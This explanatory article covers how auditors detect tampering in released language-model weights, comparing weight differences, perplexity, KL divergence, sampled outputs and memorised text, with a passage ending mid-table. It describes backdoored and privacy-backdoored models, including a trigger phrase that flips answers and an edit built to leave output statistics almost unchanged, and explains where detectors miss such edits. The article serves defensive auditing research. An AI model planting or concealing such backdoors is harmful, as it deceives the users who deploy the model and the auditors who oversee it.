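# Auditing released model weights for signs of tampering: detection metrics and their limits

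## What an auditor of released weights can compare

A language model consists of a large collection of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with the user's text. Training sets the weights, which determine what the model writes. Many developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model, run it on their own hardware and alter it. The download is a checkpoint, a saved file of weights. Several people may have handled it since the original developer made it, and any of them could have changed the weights to plant hidden behaviour.

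Auditing released weights for tampering means looking for deliberate, undisclosed changes that serve someone other than the user. The suspect model is the checkpoint under audit. The reference model is a checkpoint the auditor trusts, usually the suspect's declared ancestor. Most of the available statistics compare the two, which is hard because people routinely change weights for honest reasons.

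### Honest changes to weights

The most common reason a suspect model's weights differ from a reference's is fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model (the base) on a smaller and more specific set of texts. Subtracting the base's weights from the fine-tuned model's, matrix by matrix, gives the weight difference, ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference). Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, calls this difference a task vector and explains when the subtraction makes sense. Two networks trained from different random starting points can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, so their weights can be very different. Fine-tunes of one base mostly keep its ordering. The reference therefore has to be related to the suspect by training, for example as its base or as another fine-tune of that base, because sharing an architecture is not enough.

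Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights very little. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) found that an ordinary fine-tune of small models, with about half a billion weights or fewer, moved the matrices under study by 0.06 to 0.11% of their norm (a standard measure of a matrix's size, equal to the square root of the sum of its squared entries).

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a way to fine-tune a model with fewer computing resources. The developer keeps the base weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the weight difference, ΔW = BA. The shared inner dimension of B and A is the adapter's rank. A square matrix with 2,048 rows holds about 4.2 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter for it holds 65,536, or about 1.6% as many. People publish the adapter as a small separate file, which the user adds to the base.

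Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, to save memory. The rounding changes almost every weight without any further training. Merging combines several fine-tunes of one base model by averaging their weights or adding up their differences from the base. Crisostomi gives the example of merging a model that can code with one that speaks Japanese to get a model that can code in Japanese.

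Files like these make up a good part of what people download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied the download history of Hugging Face, the main public hub for open models. Among the most popular models, quantised versions accounted for 12.2% of downloads in 2025, LoRA and related methods for 8.8% and merges for 1.3%. Three groups that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million Hugging Face models and found large family trees of fine-tunes, some of them deep. A suspect model's immediate parent may therefore be a fine-tune that needs its own audit.

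### Backdoors and privacy backdoors

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the term "model poisoning" for attacks that directly modify a trained model to give it malicious functions. The best-studied result is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour (the payload) that appears only under a condition the attacker has chosen (the trigger).

Khilar built a harmless backdoor into a model that answers questions about capital cities. Users often suggest an answer when they ask. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model replies that it is Lima. If the words "Quartz ledger:" precede the same question, the model agrees that it is Quito. The phrase is the trigger, and agreeing with a wrong answer is the payload. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, was close to 100% for such models, while accuracy on ordinary questions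 was about 88%, the same as without the backdoor.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the trigger "Quartz ledger:". The model reads text as tokens, short pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, here of 49,152. The trigger is four tokens long, and there are roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ possible sequences of that length. A trigger also doesn't have to be a phrase. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) lists other kinds from the literature, including the topic of the prompt and a mention of events after the model's training data ends.

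A privacy backdoor is a change to a pretrained model that makes it leak more about the data a victim later fine-tunes it on. The fine-tuning itself triggers the leak. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, made it easier for an outsider to tell whether a given record was in the fine-tuning data (membership inference). Feng and Tramèr (2024), in a paper also titled *Privacy Backdoors*, recovered individual training examples. This complicates an audit because the harm does not exist until the model is fine-tuned on private data, which has not yet happened when the auditor examines the weights.

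The definition of tampering includes intent, which no statistic measures. Honest fine-tuning, merging or compression can also weaken a model's safeguards, as Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in guidance covered by Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. An auditor can establish only that a change exists, or that it looks unlike the changes honest developers make.

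### Identical copies and declared derivatives

In the simpler case, the suspect model should be an exact copy of the reference, such as the same model from a mirror site. A cryptographic hash is enough to check this. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a short string called a digest. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different digest, and the function is designed so that finding a second file with the same digest should be infeasible. For models, which usually consist of several files, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes a signed list with a hash for every file. The recipient recomputes the hashes from the files on disk, and all of them have to match.

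Comparing a file's hash with the published one detects even a one-bit change, but the auditor needs to get the published hash from a trusted source. A match shows only that the file is the one its publisher released, and the publisher could have planted something in the weights beforehand. A mismatch may be innocent, since saving the same weights in another file format changes the bytes but not the values. The auditor can then load both models and subtract their weights. The weights are the same if and only if every entry of the difference is exactly zero.

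A declared fine-tune, quantisation or merge will have a different hash from the base model, and subtracting one set of weights from the other will give nonzero numbers nearly everywhere. Because these differences are expected, they are not evidence of tampering. The auditor has to judge whether the change is abnormal for a model of that kind, and there is no exact test for that.

An auditor can still check some derivatives by direct comparison. If a publisher names the quantisation tool and its settings, and the tool always rounds the same way, the auditor can quantise the reference and compare the results. The auditor can also repeat a merge if its ingredients and proportions are published, apart from small rounding effects. For an adapter, Lelle (2026) points out in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* that a hash can verify the base, so only the adapter remains in doubt.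 Repeating a full fine-tune is rarely possible because it requires the original training data, and Longpre and colleagues found that only about 39% of downloads in 2025 were of models whose training data was disclosed and available.

### Levels of access

How well an auditor can judge whether a model's weights are abnormal depends on what the auditor can compare them with. For an auditor who has the suspect model's weights and one clean reference, Petrowitsch and colleagues sort the available methods by what each one compares.

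- **Weights.** The auditor computes ΔW and studies its size, or the few directions in which it acts most strongly. This requires no text and no running of the suspect.
- **Activations.** These are the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it reads. The auditor feeds both models the same text and subtracts one set from the other.
- **Outputs.** At each position a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the auditor can compare these probabilities or the text that results.

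Two measures of model outputs are common. Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average loss per token on a text, exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ)), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens, and a lower figure means that it predicted the text better. The perplexity gap is the difference between the suspect and reference models' perplexities on the same text. KL divergence compares the two models' whole distributions, P and Q, using KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), summed over the vocabulary. It is zero when the predictions agree exactly and grows as they diverge. Memorisation measures, another kind of output test, record how readily a model completes a particular passage word for word, which can reveal unusual training on that passage.

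With a single reference, an auditor can see what changed in the weights but not whether honest fine-tuning usually makes the same changes. Khilar scored every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight difference acted on it, for two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one base. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.78, so most of what the score measured was a property of the base. To correct for this, the auditor computes the same score on a set of honest fine-tunes, called the clean population. Each raw score σ then becomes z = (σ − μ)/s, where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of that score in the clean population. The smallest set that worked for Khilar was five clean models plus a separate reference, and the clean models did not have to share the suspect's task.

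Even then, the population may lack the right kind of untampered model. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained controls on the same prompts as their backdoored models, including the trigger phrase, but with normal answers. One of their weight statistics ranked the trigger as highly in a control as in a backdoored model. A phrase can therefore rank highly because the model learned to recognize it during fine-tuning, even if it triggers no backdoor.

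Some auditors also have known tampered models, which they can use to train a classifier. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) used 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for each of three model families. They reduced each adapter to 20 numbers describing the size and shape of its weight difference, then fitted a logistic regression, a simple formula that turns those numbers into a score between 0 and 1. The method doesn't require running the suspect adapter, but it does need 500 labelled examples per family, and adapters poisoned by a different kind of attacker may not resemble those examples. Older classifiers of this sort needed even more. NIST notes that one influential design requires thousands of specially trained models.

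An auditor who has only the suspect model's weights can still run the model, measure its perplexity on public text, check whether it recites particular passages and look for matrices with odd proportions. Without a baseline, though, only gross anomalies mean much. A LoRA adapter is a partial exception because it is already a weight difference.

The last case is access to outputs alone, as with a model behind an online service. If the service returns probabilities, the auditor can still measure perplexity, and can also measure KL divergence if they can run a reference model alongside. If it returns only text, the auditor has to test behaviour. Lelle did this by putting a fixed set of phrases in front of test inputs and counting how often the answers flipped. The approach worked best when some of the phrases shared tokens with the real trigger, which an auditor can achieve only by luck or good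 guessing.

### Detection as a hypothesis test

The auditor makes the decision the same way for any statistic, by picking a threshold and flagging any model that scores above it. The null hypothesis is that the suspect is an honest model. The null distribution is the spread of scores that honest models produce, and the scores of the clean population are a sample from it. The false-positive rate is the share of clean models that the test flags, and the true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of tampered models that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

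AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC in many papers), summarizes a test's performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen tampered model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. A high AUROC can hide weak detection at low false-positive rates. Wen and colleagues report both measures for membership inference, which is scored the same way. With an untampered model and a set of real-world personal records, the AUROC was 0.860, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the test caught only 4.9% of the records it should have. After tampering, the figures were 0.995 and 87.4%.

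Auditors care about how a test performs at low false-positive rates because tampered models are presumably rare. If a hub screens 10,000 adapters, ten of them tampered, a test with a 90% true-positive rate and a 1% false-positive rate would flag about nine tampered adapters and a hundred clean ones.

A small set of clean models cannot support a claim of a very low false-positive rate. Suppose an auditor sets the threshold at the highest score among n clean models. If the next clean model comes from the same source, it has a 1 in n + 1 chance of scoring higher, which is one in six for five models. Khilar based the detection threshold for one of three architectures on a single held-out clean model, so the chance there is one in two. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had no false positives among 50 benign test adapters per family, but at 95% confidence that result is compatible with a true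 rate of nearly 6%. Although a high score is evidence of tampering, a low score does not clear a model, and cryptographers have proved that no efficient test exists for certain constructed backdoors.

All of these rates also assume that the suspect's maker trained it the way the auditor trained the clean population. An invented example shows what happens when the maker trained it differently. Suppose the statistic is the size of the weight difference as a percentage of the base's size. The auditor's own fine-tunes score around 0.10 and never above 0.12, so the auditor sets the threshold at 0.13. Suppose also that tampering always raises the score by 50%, and that the score is proportional to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights.

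| Learning rate | Honest model | Tampered model | Effect of a 0.13 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the auditor's | 0.05 | 0.075 | Flags neither |
| Same as the auditor's | 0.10 | 0.15 | Flags the tampered model only |
| Twice the auditor's | 0.20 | 0.30 | Flags both |

The tampered model scores higher than the honest one in every row, so the AUROC within each recipe is 1. The threshold correctly separates the two models in one row out of three.

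Lelle found nearly the same problem with real adapters. The variation in size among an adapter's matrices gave an AUROC of 1.000 at ranks 8, 16 and 32, but the threshold from rank 16 caught no tampered adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. Lelle tested only six adapters at each of ranks 8 and 32, but that is enough to show a failure this complete. Lelle's solution is to calibrate separately for each rank, which is feasible because the configuration file that comes with the adapter lists its rank.

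The downloaded files may not include the learning rate. Khilar's original detector flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual rate, with scores 5 and 6% above the threshold. Unusually small weight changes caused these false alarms, whereas an unusually large change caused the one in the invented example. This detector compares the suspect's change with a clean fine-tune's, so it can flag a change for being too small as well as too large. Rescaling every model's weight difference to a typical clean size before the comparison reduced the false alarms from two to zero, and the detector still flagged every backdoored model in that run. Rescaling suits a statistic that looks for a pattern within the weight difference. In the invented example, size was the only signal, so rescaling would give the honest and tampered models the same score.

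## Experiments on perplexity and output distributions

An auditor who can run both the suspect model and the reference usually begins by giving them the same ordinary text and comparing their predictions. This requires no guess about the trigger or the payload, and it takes little more compute than running each model once. The result is an average over many tokens. Researchers have computed this average for several models that they tampered with themselves.

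### Perplexity gap, mean KL divergence and top-1 agreement

Let L(S) and L(R) be the average loss per token of the suspect and the reference on a text of N tokens. The perplexity gap is

exp(L(S)) − exp(L(R)).

A five-point gap in perplexity is large if the reference's perplexity is 8 and small if it is 150, so it is often easier to compare losses. The difference L(S) − L(R) is the logarithm of the ratio of the two perplexities, so a difference of 0.01 means the perplexities are about 1% apart.

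Mean next-token KL divergence uses each model's whole prediction, not only the probability of the token that came next. If pₜ and qₜ are the reference's and the suspect's distributions at position t, then

mean KL = (1/N) Σₜ KL(pₜ‖qₜ).

Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first:

top-1 agreement = (1/N) × (number of positions where argmax pₜ = argmax qₜ).

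KL divergence can reveal a change that perplexity and top-1 agreement miss. Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, and at one position the reference gives Lima a probability of 0.6, Quito 0.3 and Cusco 0.1, while the suspect gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. If the next word in the text is Lima, both models have the same loss there and both rank Lima first, so perplexity and top-1 agreement show no change. The KL divergence is 0.3 ln 3 + 0.1 ln(1/3), or about 0.22.

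Perplexity can also stay flat when some tokens become more likely and others less likely, because the changes cancel in the average. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) compared quantised models with their originals token by token and found that the log-probabilities looked like the original ones with symmetric noise added, so the average hardly moved. The paper recommends reporting KL divergence alongside perplexity. KL divergence is never negative at any position, so it cannot cancel in this way.

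The drawback of KL divergence is that storing whole predictions takes a lot of space. For a model with a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) puts the reference model's stored predictions at roughly 500 GB per million positions. Keeping only the 60 most likely tokens at each position reduces this to less than half a gigabyte, but makes the result approximate.

### How averaging dilutes a local change

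Suppose that tampering raises the loss by d on a fraction f of the tokens in the test text. If the average loss was L before tampering, it becomes (1 − f)L + f(L + d) = L + fd, and the perplexity grows by a factor of exp(fd).

Suppose a reference has a perplexity of 8 and d is 5, so the affected tokens have become about 148 times less likely.

| Share of tokens affected | Shift in average loss | Suspect's perplexity |
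|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 13.19 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 8.41 |
| 0.1% | 0.005 | 8.04 |
| 0.01% | 0.0005 | 8.004 |
| None | 0 | 8 |

The last row matters most for backdoors. Ordinary text is very unlikely to contain a trigger like "Quartz ledger:", so f is zero, and adding more text of the same kind doesn't help. Dilution also affects the other two averages, since mean KL shrinks in proportion to f and top-1 agreement cannot fall by more than f. In practice, an average over ordinary text detects the side effects of tampering but reveals almost nothing about the payload.

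Legitimate changes to a model can affect its output distributions just as unevenly. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compared a reasoning model with its 3-bit version at each token position on maths problems. The two differed most at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", where the model may turn to a new line of reasoning, and barely at all on the tokens that carry out a calculation. An auditor who has computed the KL divergence at every position can examine the largest values and where they occur without running either model again.

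### Privacy backdoors and the perplexity gap

In April 2024, Wen and colleagues were among the first to describe privacy backdoors, and they also reported how their tampered models performed on ordinary text. In their scenario, an attacker changes the weights of a clean pretrained model but not its architecture, uploads the result, and has no further control over it. A victim downloads the model, fine-tunes it on private data and lets the public query it. The attacker already has a list of records of interest and uses the model's responses to work out which of them were in the private data. The tampered model has to perform about as well as the original, or the victim would have no reason to choose it.

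The table shows validation perplexity (converted from loss) before the victim fine-tuned the model, and the share of records the attacker could later detect at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Model and records | Loss, clean | Loss, tampered | Perplexity, clean | Perplexity, tampered | Detected, clean | Detected, tampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-125M, invented personal details | 3.99 | 3.80 | 54.1 | 44.7 | 24.2% | 96.3% |
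| GPT-Neo-125M, records from a public privacy dataset | 3.99 | 3.99 | 54.1 | 54.1 | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| ClinicalBERT, invented patient records | 5.01 | 1.42 | 149.9 | 4.1 | 2.4% | 93.3% |

ClinicalBERT predicts hidden words from the text on both sides of them, so its figures are not strictly perplexities and cannot be compared with those in the other rows.

A perplexity gap test would miss the second case. The losses agree to two decimal places, so the perplexities differ by less than 1%, yet the attacker's detection rate rose almost eighteenfold. In the other two cases the loss fell. A test that flags a model only when it predicts worse than its reference would pass all three. A two-sided test would flag the first, whose perplexity is 17% lower than its reference's, and the third, whose perplexity is lower by a factor of 36. The tampering included further training on text of the same kind as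 the validation text, which probably explains the improvement.

A lower perplexity is suspicious only if nothing else explains it. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the clean GPT-Neo model, its loss fell from 3.99 to 3.19, a far larger improvement than tampering produced in the same model. A lower perplexity is therefore strong evidence that a supposed copy of the original has been altered, but weak evidence that a declared fine-tune has been tampered with. A hash would expose an altered copy more easily, and Wen and colleagues recommend that developers publish checksums. Victims cannot count on noticing the tampering after fine-tuning either, because the clean and tampered GPT-Neo models then both had a loss of 3.19.

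The contrast in detection rates may be partly due to the test that Wen and colleagues used. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports 82.6% detection on an untampered GPT-2 model after full fine-tuning, and 1.5% after LoRA. This newer test uses only the positions where the model predicts the wrong token, because at other positions the fine-tuned and pretrained models both tend to give the right token a high probability. Untampered models may therefore leak more about their training data than the table suggests.

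It is less clear what an attacker gives up to keep the perplexity unchanged. Wen and colleagues found a trade-off in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, where the versions that kept more of their original accuracy leaked less. They found no such loss of ability in language models. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the trade-off between stealth and strength inherent, which is a stronger claim than those measurements support. The survey also notes that the experiments covered only fairly small models; the largest language model had 2.7 billion parameters.

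Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, tested models with up to 32 billion parameters. They planted a different privacy backdoor, one that lets an attacker extract the text of the victim's fine-tuning queries, and checked for side effects with benchmarks instead of perplexity. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the clean and tampered versions of Qwen2.5-7B both scored 71.3, and the other models' scores changed by at most one point. On AlpacaEval 2, which rates answers to open-ended instructions, every tampered model scored 2.0 to 6.3 points higher than its clean counterpart. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) likewise reports no loss of performance from a privacy backdoor in federated fine-tuning, where several parties train a shared model without pooling their data.

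Benchmarks are a weak check for tampering because scores can stay the same after changes that KL divergence would show. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) added increasing amounts of noise to models and found that accuracy stayed at its original level as long as the KL divergence from the original model was below 0.01.

### An edited model with almost unchanged predictions

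*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) showed that KL divergence can also miss tampering. In a study called Neural Sentinel, Tanveer changed about 0.0002% of the weights of Phi-2, a model with 2.78 billion parameters, so that a trigger made it print a short, harmless marker. On eight fixed prompts without the trigger, the mean KL divergence between the original and edited models was 0.000015, and top-1 agreement was 100%.

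For comparison, Tanveer fine-tuned GPT-2 twice on the same public text, changing only the random seed. The mean KL divergence between these two untampered models was 0.0566, about 3,770 times the Phi-2 value. Tanveer cautions that GPT-2 and Phi-2 are different models, so the result gives a sense of how much untampered models vary but does not set a noise level for Phi-2. The eight prompts also test only next-token predictions, not complete answers or task performance.

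The eight prompts cover few positions. Tanveer reports top-1 agreement of 98.2%, 87.3% and 83.6% for three other models, which correspond to 54, 48 and 46 positions out of 55. If Phi-2 was also tested on about 55 positions, full agreement is still compatible with a disagreement rate of about 5% on similar text. Very small KL values are also vulnerable to rounding error. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, found that standard formulas return mostly rounding noise once the true value falls to about 0.0005 in 16-bit arithmetic, or 0.00000006 in 32-bit. An auditor relying on a figure like 0.000015 should compute it in at least 32-bit precision.

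Phi-2 was also the only one of Tanveer's six edited models to meet the study's criterion for a small change, a mean KL divergence below 0.01 on each of the eight prompts. An edited DeepSeek model failed despite an overall mean of 0.0025, so its divergence on at least one prompt must have been well above the rest. That model and two others did not reproduce the intended output when Tanveer checked them, which leaves three working backdoors. Besides Phi-2, these were Llama-3.2-3B, with a mean KL of 0.133, and Phi-4-mini, with 4.678. Phi-4-mini's perplexity on the prompts rose from 32.57 to 10,894, which any gap test would catch.

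In an older result for GPT-2, the tampered version had a mean KL divergence of 0.926 from the original, while an honest fine-tune had 0.862. A threshold between the two would be very fragile, since a slightly longer honest fine-tune could exceed it.

The edit to Phi-2 was easy to see in the weights. Tanveer measured how much each row of a matrix had changed and expressed the largest change as a z-score across all the rows. Anything above 3 counted as an outlier, and the edited Phi-2 reached 226. If only one of n rows changes, by an amount c, the mean change is c/n and the standard deviation is c√(n − 1)/n. The z-score is then √(n − 1), whatever the value of c. Phi-2's token matrices have 51,200 rows, which gives 226.27, the score Tanveer reports. The score therefore shows that the edit was confined to one row of the matrix, but it doesn't measure how large the edit was.

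Harmless changes also produce outliers. In a separate comparison on Llama-3.2-3B, Tanveer's weight test flagged both a backdoor trained with LoRA, whose highest z-score was 14.64, and a harmless LoRA fine-tune, whose highest was 14.08.

Tanveer also built a scanner that can work without a reference model. It feeds rare and special tokens to the model being tested and searches its output for suspicious content, such as requests to run a program. It then returns one of three verdicts. The results for 22 models were as follows.

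| | Backdoored | Suspicious | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tampered models | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean models | 0 | 17 | 0 |

Only the scanner's strongest verdict separated tampered models from clean ones, catching four of the five tampered models with no false positives. However, Tanveer had refined the scanner's rules on the same models, so the results don't show how accurate it would be on new ones. The "suspicious" verdict was almost uninformative because every clean model received it, and the scanner cleared no models.

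### Tests on sampled outputs

Phi-2's near-perfect agreement came from comparing probabilities directly, which anyone with the weights can do. For a model behind a service that returns only text, the auditor has to compare samples. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample test, a standard way to ask whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. They draw several completions from each model for the same prompts and count the positions at which two completions have the same token. If the models are identical, a completion from one should match a completion from the other as often as it matches another from the same model. Their statistic is

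(average match within the suspect's sample) + (average match within the reference's sample) − 2 × (average match between the samples).

To find out how large this gets by chance, the auditor shuffles the completions between the two samples many times and recomputes it.

The test had a median power, or true-positive rate, of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models, using 25 prompts, ten completions per prompt and a 5% false-positive rate. It was much weaker when the only change was a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. It detected a fine-tune of Llama-3 8B more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that 11 differed detectably from the weights Meta had released.

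*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found the test less reliable. The test's power against quantised versions of smaller models stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, the rate at which a test at the 5% level rejects by chance. The paper also found large distances between honest copies of the same model running on different software, so a rejection may mean only that the service and the auditor run the model differently.

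Later tests get more information out of each query. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses a local copy of the reference model to rank the service's responses. If the models are the same, these ranks should be spread evenly. The paper does not test the method against an operator who knows about it and could send unusual-looking prompts to the genuine model. *DiFR* (2025) points out that generation becomes almost deterministic if both sides use the same random seed, which makes it much harder for an altered model to pass as the original.

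Some services return log-probabilities for the most likely tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x" several times, averages each token's log-probability and compares the averages over time. Averaging is necessary because the log-probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same. On 290 altered versions of five models, the test had an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the test by Gao and colleagues, and it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Every method had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tunes.

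The choice of prompt can matter more than the number of samples. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts after which the two most likely tokens are almost exactly tied. Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely tokens. If a change in the weights puts one of the tied tokens ahead by 0.005 in log-probability, the odds at temperature 1 are 1.005 to 1, which is too small a difference to notice. At temperature 0.001, the same lead gives odds of exp(0.005/0.001), or about 148 to 1. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier tests that use only the model's text output.

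The altered models in these experiments came from fine-tuning, quantisation, random noise or the removal of weights. Most of these changes touch a large part of the network and so affect nearly every prediction, which helps explain why one letter can reveal a change when eight prompts could not reveal Tanveer's. None of them was a narrow edit designed to leave ordinary text unchanged. The tests also don't distinguish malicious changes from harmless ones, and Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues don't try to.

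### Honest variation and the smallest visible change

Quantisation alone can shift perplexity more than tampering does. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, quantising a fine-tuned GPT-Neo-125M to 4 bits raised its loss from 3.19 to 3.58 and its perplexity from about 24 to 36. Tampering had changed the pretrained model's loss by at most 0.19.

The dilution formula converts such a shift into a detection limit. With d = 5 again, tampering would have to affect about 8% of tokens to move the average by the same 0.39. An auditor who compares a 4-bit file of this model with the full-precision original could therefore overlook tampering that affects 5% of tokens. The limit is much lower if the auditor can quantise the reference with the same tool and compare the suspect file with the result, because both files then have the shift caused by quantisation.

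Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, measured how much models differ without tampering, across many more models. They computed the log-probability that each model gave to 10,000 whole texts, and estimated the KL divergence between two models from how much the difference in their log-probabilities varied from text to text. The median was 0.40 bits per byte between a base model and its fine-tune, 0.44 for 8-bit quantisation and 0.49 for 4-bit. These values are for whole texts, so they cannot serve as thresholds for the next-token averages above.

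Kishino and colleagues also found that 8-bit quantisation shifts related models in nearly the same direction. Among eight Llama 2 models, the patterns of change across texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means identical in direction, compared with 0.67 for models from different families. An auditor could check whether a file described as an 8-bit copy has changed as 8-bit copies usually do, although nobody appears to have tried this on tampered models.

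A small mean KL divergence limits how many positions can have a large divergence. Because the divergence at each position is never negative, the share of positions with a divergence above x cannot exceed the mean divided by x. If the mean over 100,000 tokens is 0.001, at most 100 of them can have a divergence above 1. A small perplexity gap sets no such limit, because better predictions on some tokens can cancel out worse ones on others. The limit applies only to the text that the auditor used. A trigger that does not occur in that text can change the model's predictions by any amount without affecting the mean.

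## Experiments on memorised text

An auditor can let the suspect model generate text freely and look for the trigger in its output, instead of averaging over ordinary text. This can work because models memorise some of their training examples, and an attacker who trains a backdoor into a model usually uses examples that contain the trigger.

These poisoning examples repeatedly pair the same trigger with the payload. Nothing else in the prompt helps the model predict the payload, so it has to store the connection. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) showed how much memorisation depends on whether the prompt contains the answer. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to label bank customers' questions and add a four-digit reference code to each label. In one version, the customer's message also contained the code. The model learned to copy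 it, and after 64 repetitions of each example it showed almost no memory of the codes once the researchers hid them. When the message never contained the code, the model ranked at least half of the codes first among all 10,000 possibilities after 16 repetitions.

A backdoor with a fixed reply resembles the hidden codes, because an ordinary question gives no hint of the reply. Khilar's payload makes the model agree with whatever answer the user suggests. This is closer to the visible codes, because the model can copy the answer from the prompt. By this analogy, Khilar's payload should leave less memorised text than a fixed reply would, although Schwarzschild and colleagues tested codes, not backdoors.

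### Extraction rate, exposure and loss ratio

The verbatim extraction rate is the share of a model's outputs that contain a given passage word for word. An auditor can measure it without access to the model's probabilities, but it misses text that the model has only partly memorised.

Canary exposure can detect weaker traces. A canary is a made-up string that a tester inserts into training data to find out whether the model memorises it. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, compare the canary with every other string of the same format that the tester could have inserted. If there are N such candidates, including the canary, and the model gives the canary the r-th highest probability among them, then

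exposure = log₂ N − log₂ r.

Suppose the canary is "My code is 2893". There are 10,000 four-digit codes, and log₂ 10,000 is 13.29. If the model ranks 2893 first, its exposure is 13.29 − 0 = 13.29, the maximum. If the model ranks it 40th, its exposure is 13.29 − 5.32 = 7.97. A rank of 5,000, in the middle of the list, gives an exposure of 1. For a randomly chosen code that was not in the training data, the chance of an exposure of at least e is 2⁻ᵉ, so an exposure of at least 7.97 would occur by chance about once in 250 tries.

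When there are too many candidates to score, the tester can rank the canary against a random sample of them, but this lowers the maximum exposure the test can measure. In another experiment, Schwarzschild and colleagues used codes with 2⁴³ possible values and compared each with 19,999 others, so the highest exposure they could measure was 14.29 instead of 43.

A model may not write out a string even if the string's exposure is at the maximum. Carlini and colleagues inserted the canary "The random number is 281265017" into a set of financial news articles. The trained model ranked it first among a billion candidates, about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed by one digit. However, the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, so always taking the most probable next character would not have produced the canary. In Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences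 in emails, a canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10. That put it in the top 0.1% of candidates, but Carlini and colleagues could not have extracted it.

Besides the number of repetitions, exposure depends on when a canary appears in training and how often other canaries appear. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on the same canaries eight times each. The median exposure was 3.26 when the canaries appeared in the first fifth of training and 6.80 when they appeared in the last fifth. Earlier canaries can have the higher exposure if the learning rate falls during training. In GPT-OSS-20B, canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when all the others also appeared four times, but reached the maximum when some of the others appeared more often. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a weak trace that an example was rare in the training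 data.

An auditor of a released model has not inserted any canaries but can still compute the exposure of a suspicious string. If the string came from the model's own output, however, the model is bound to rank it highly, so the calculation of how likely a high exposure is by chance no longer holds. Raw loss is no more reliable. Carlini and colleagues point out that any decent model of English assigns a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if only the latter was in its training data.

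A reference model provides the missing comparison. For a text x, the per-record loss ratio is

loss ratio = L(S, x) / L(R, x),

where L(S, x) and L(R, x) are the suspect's and the reference's average loss per token on x. The following figures are invented.

| Text written by the suspect | Suspect's loss | Reference's loss | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursery rhyme | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Honest fine-tuning example | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
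| Poisoning example | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

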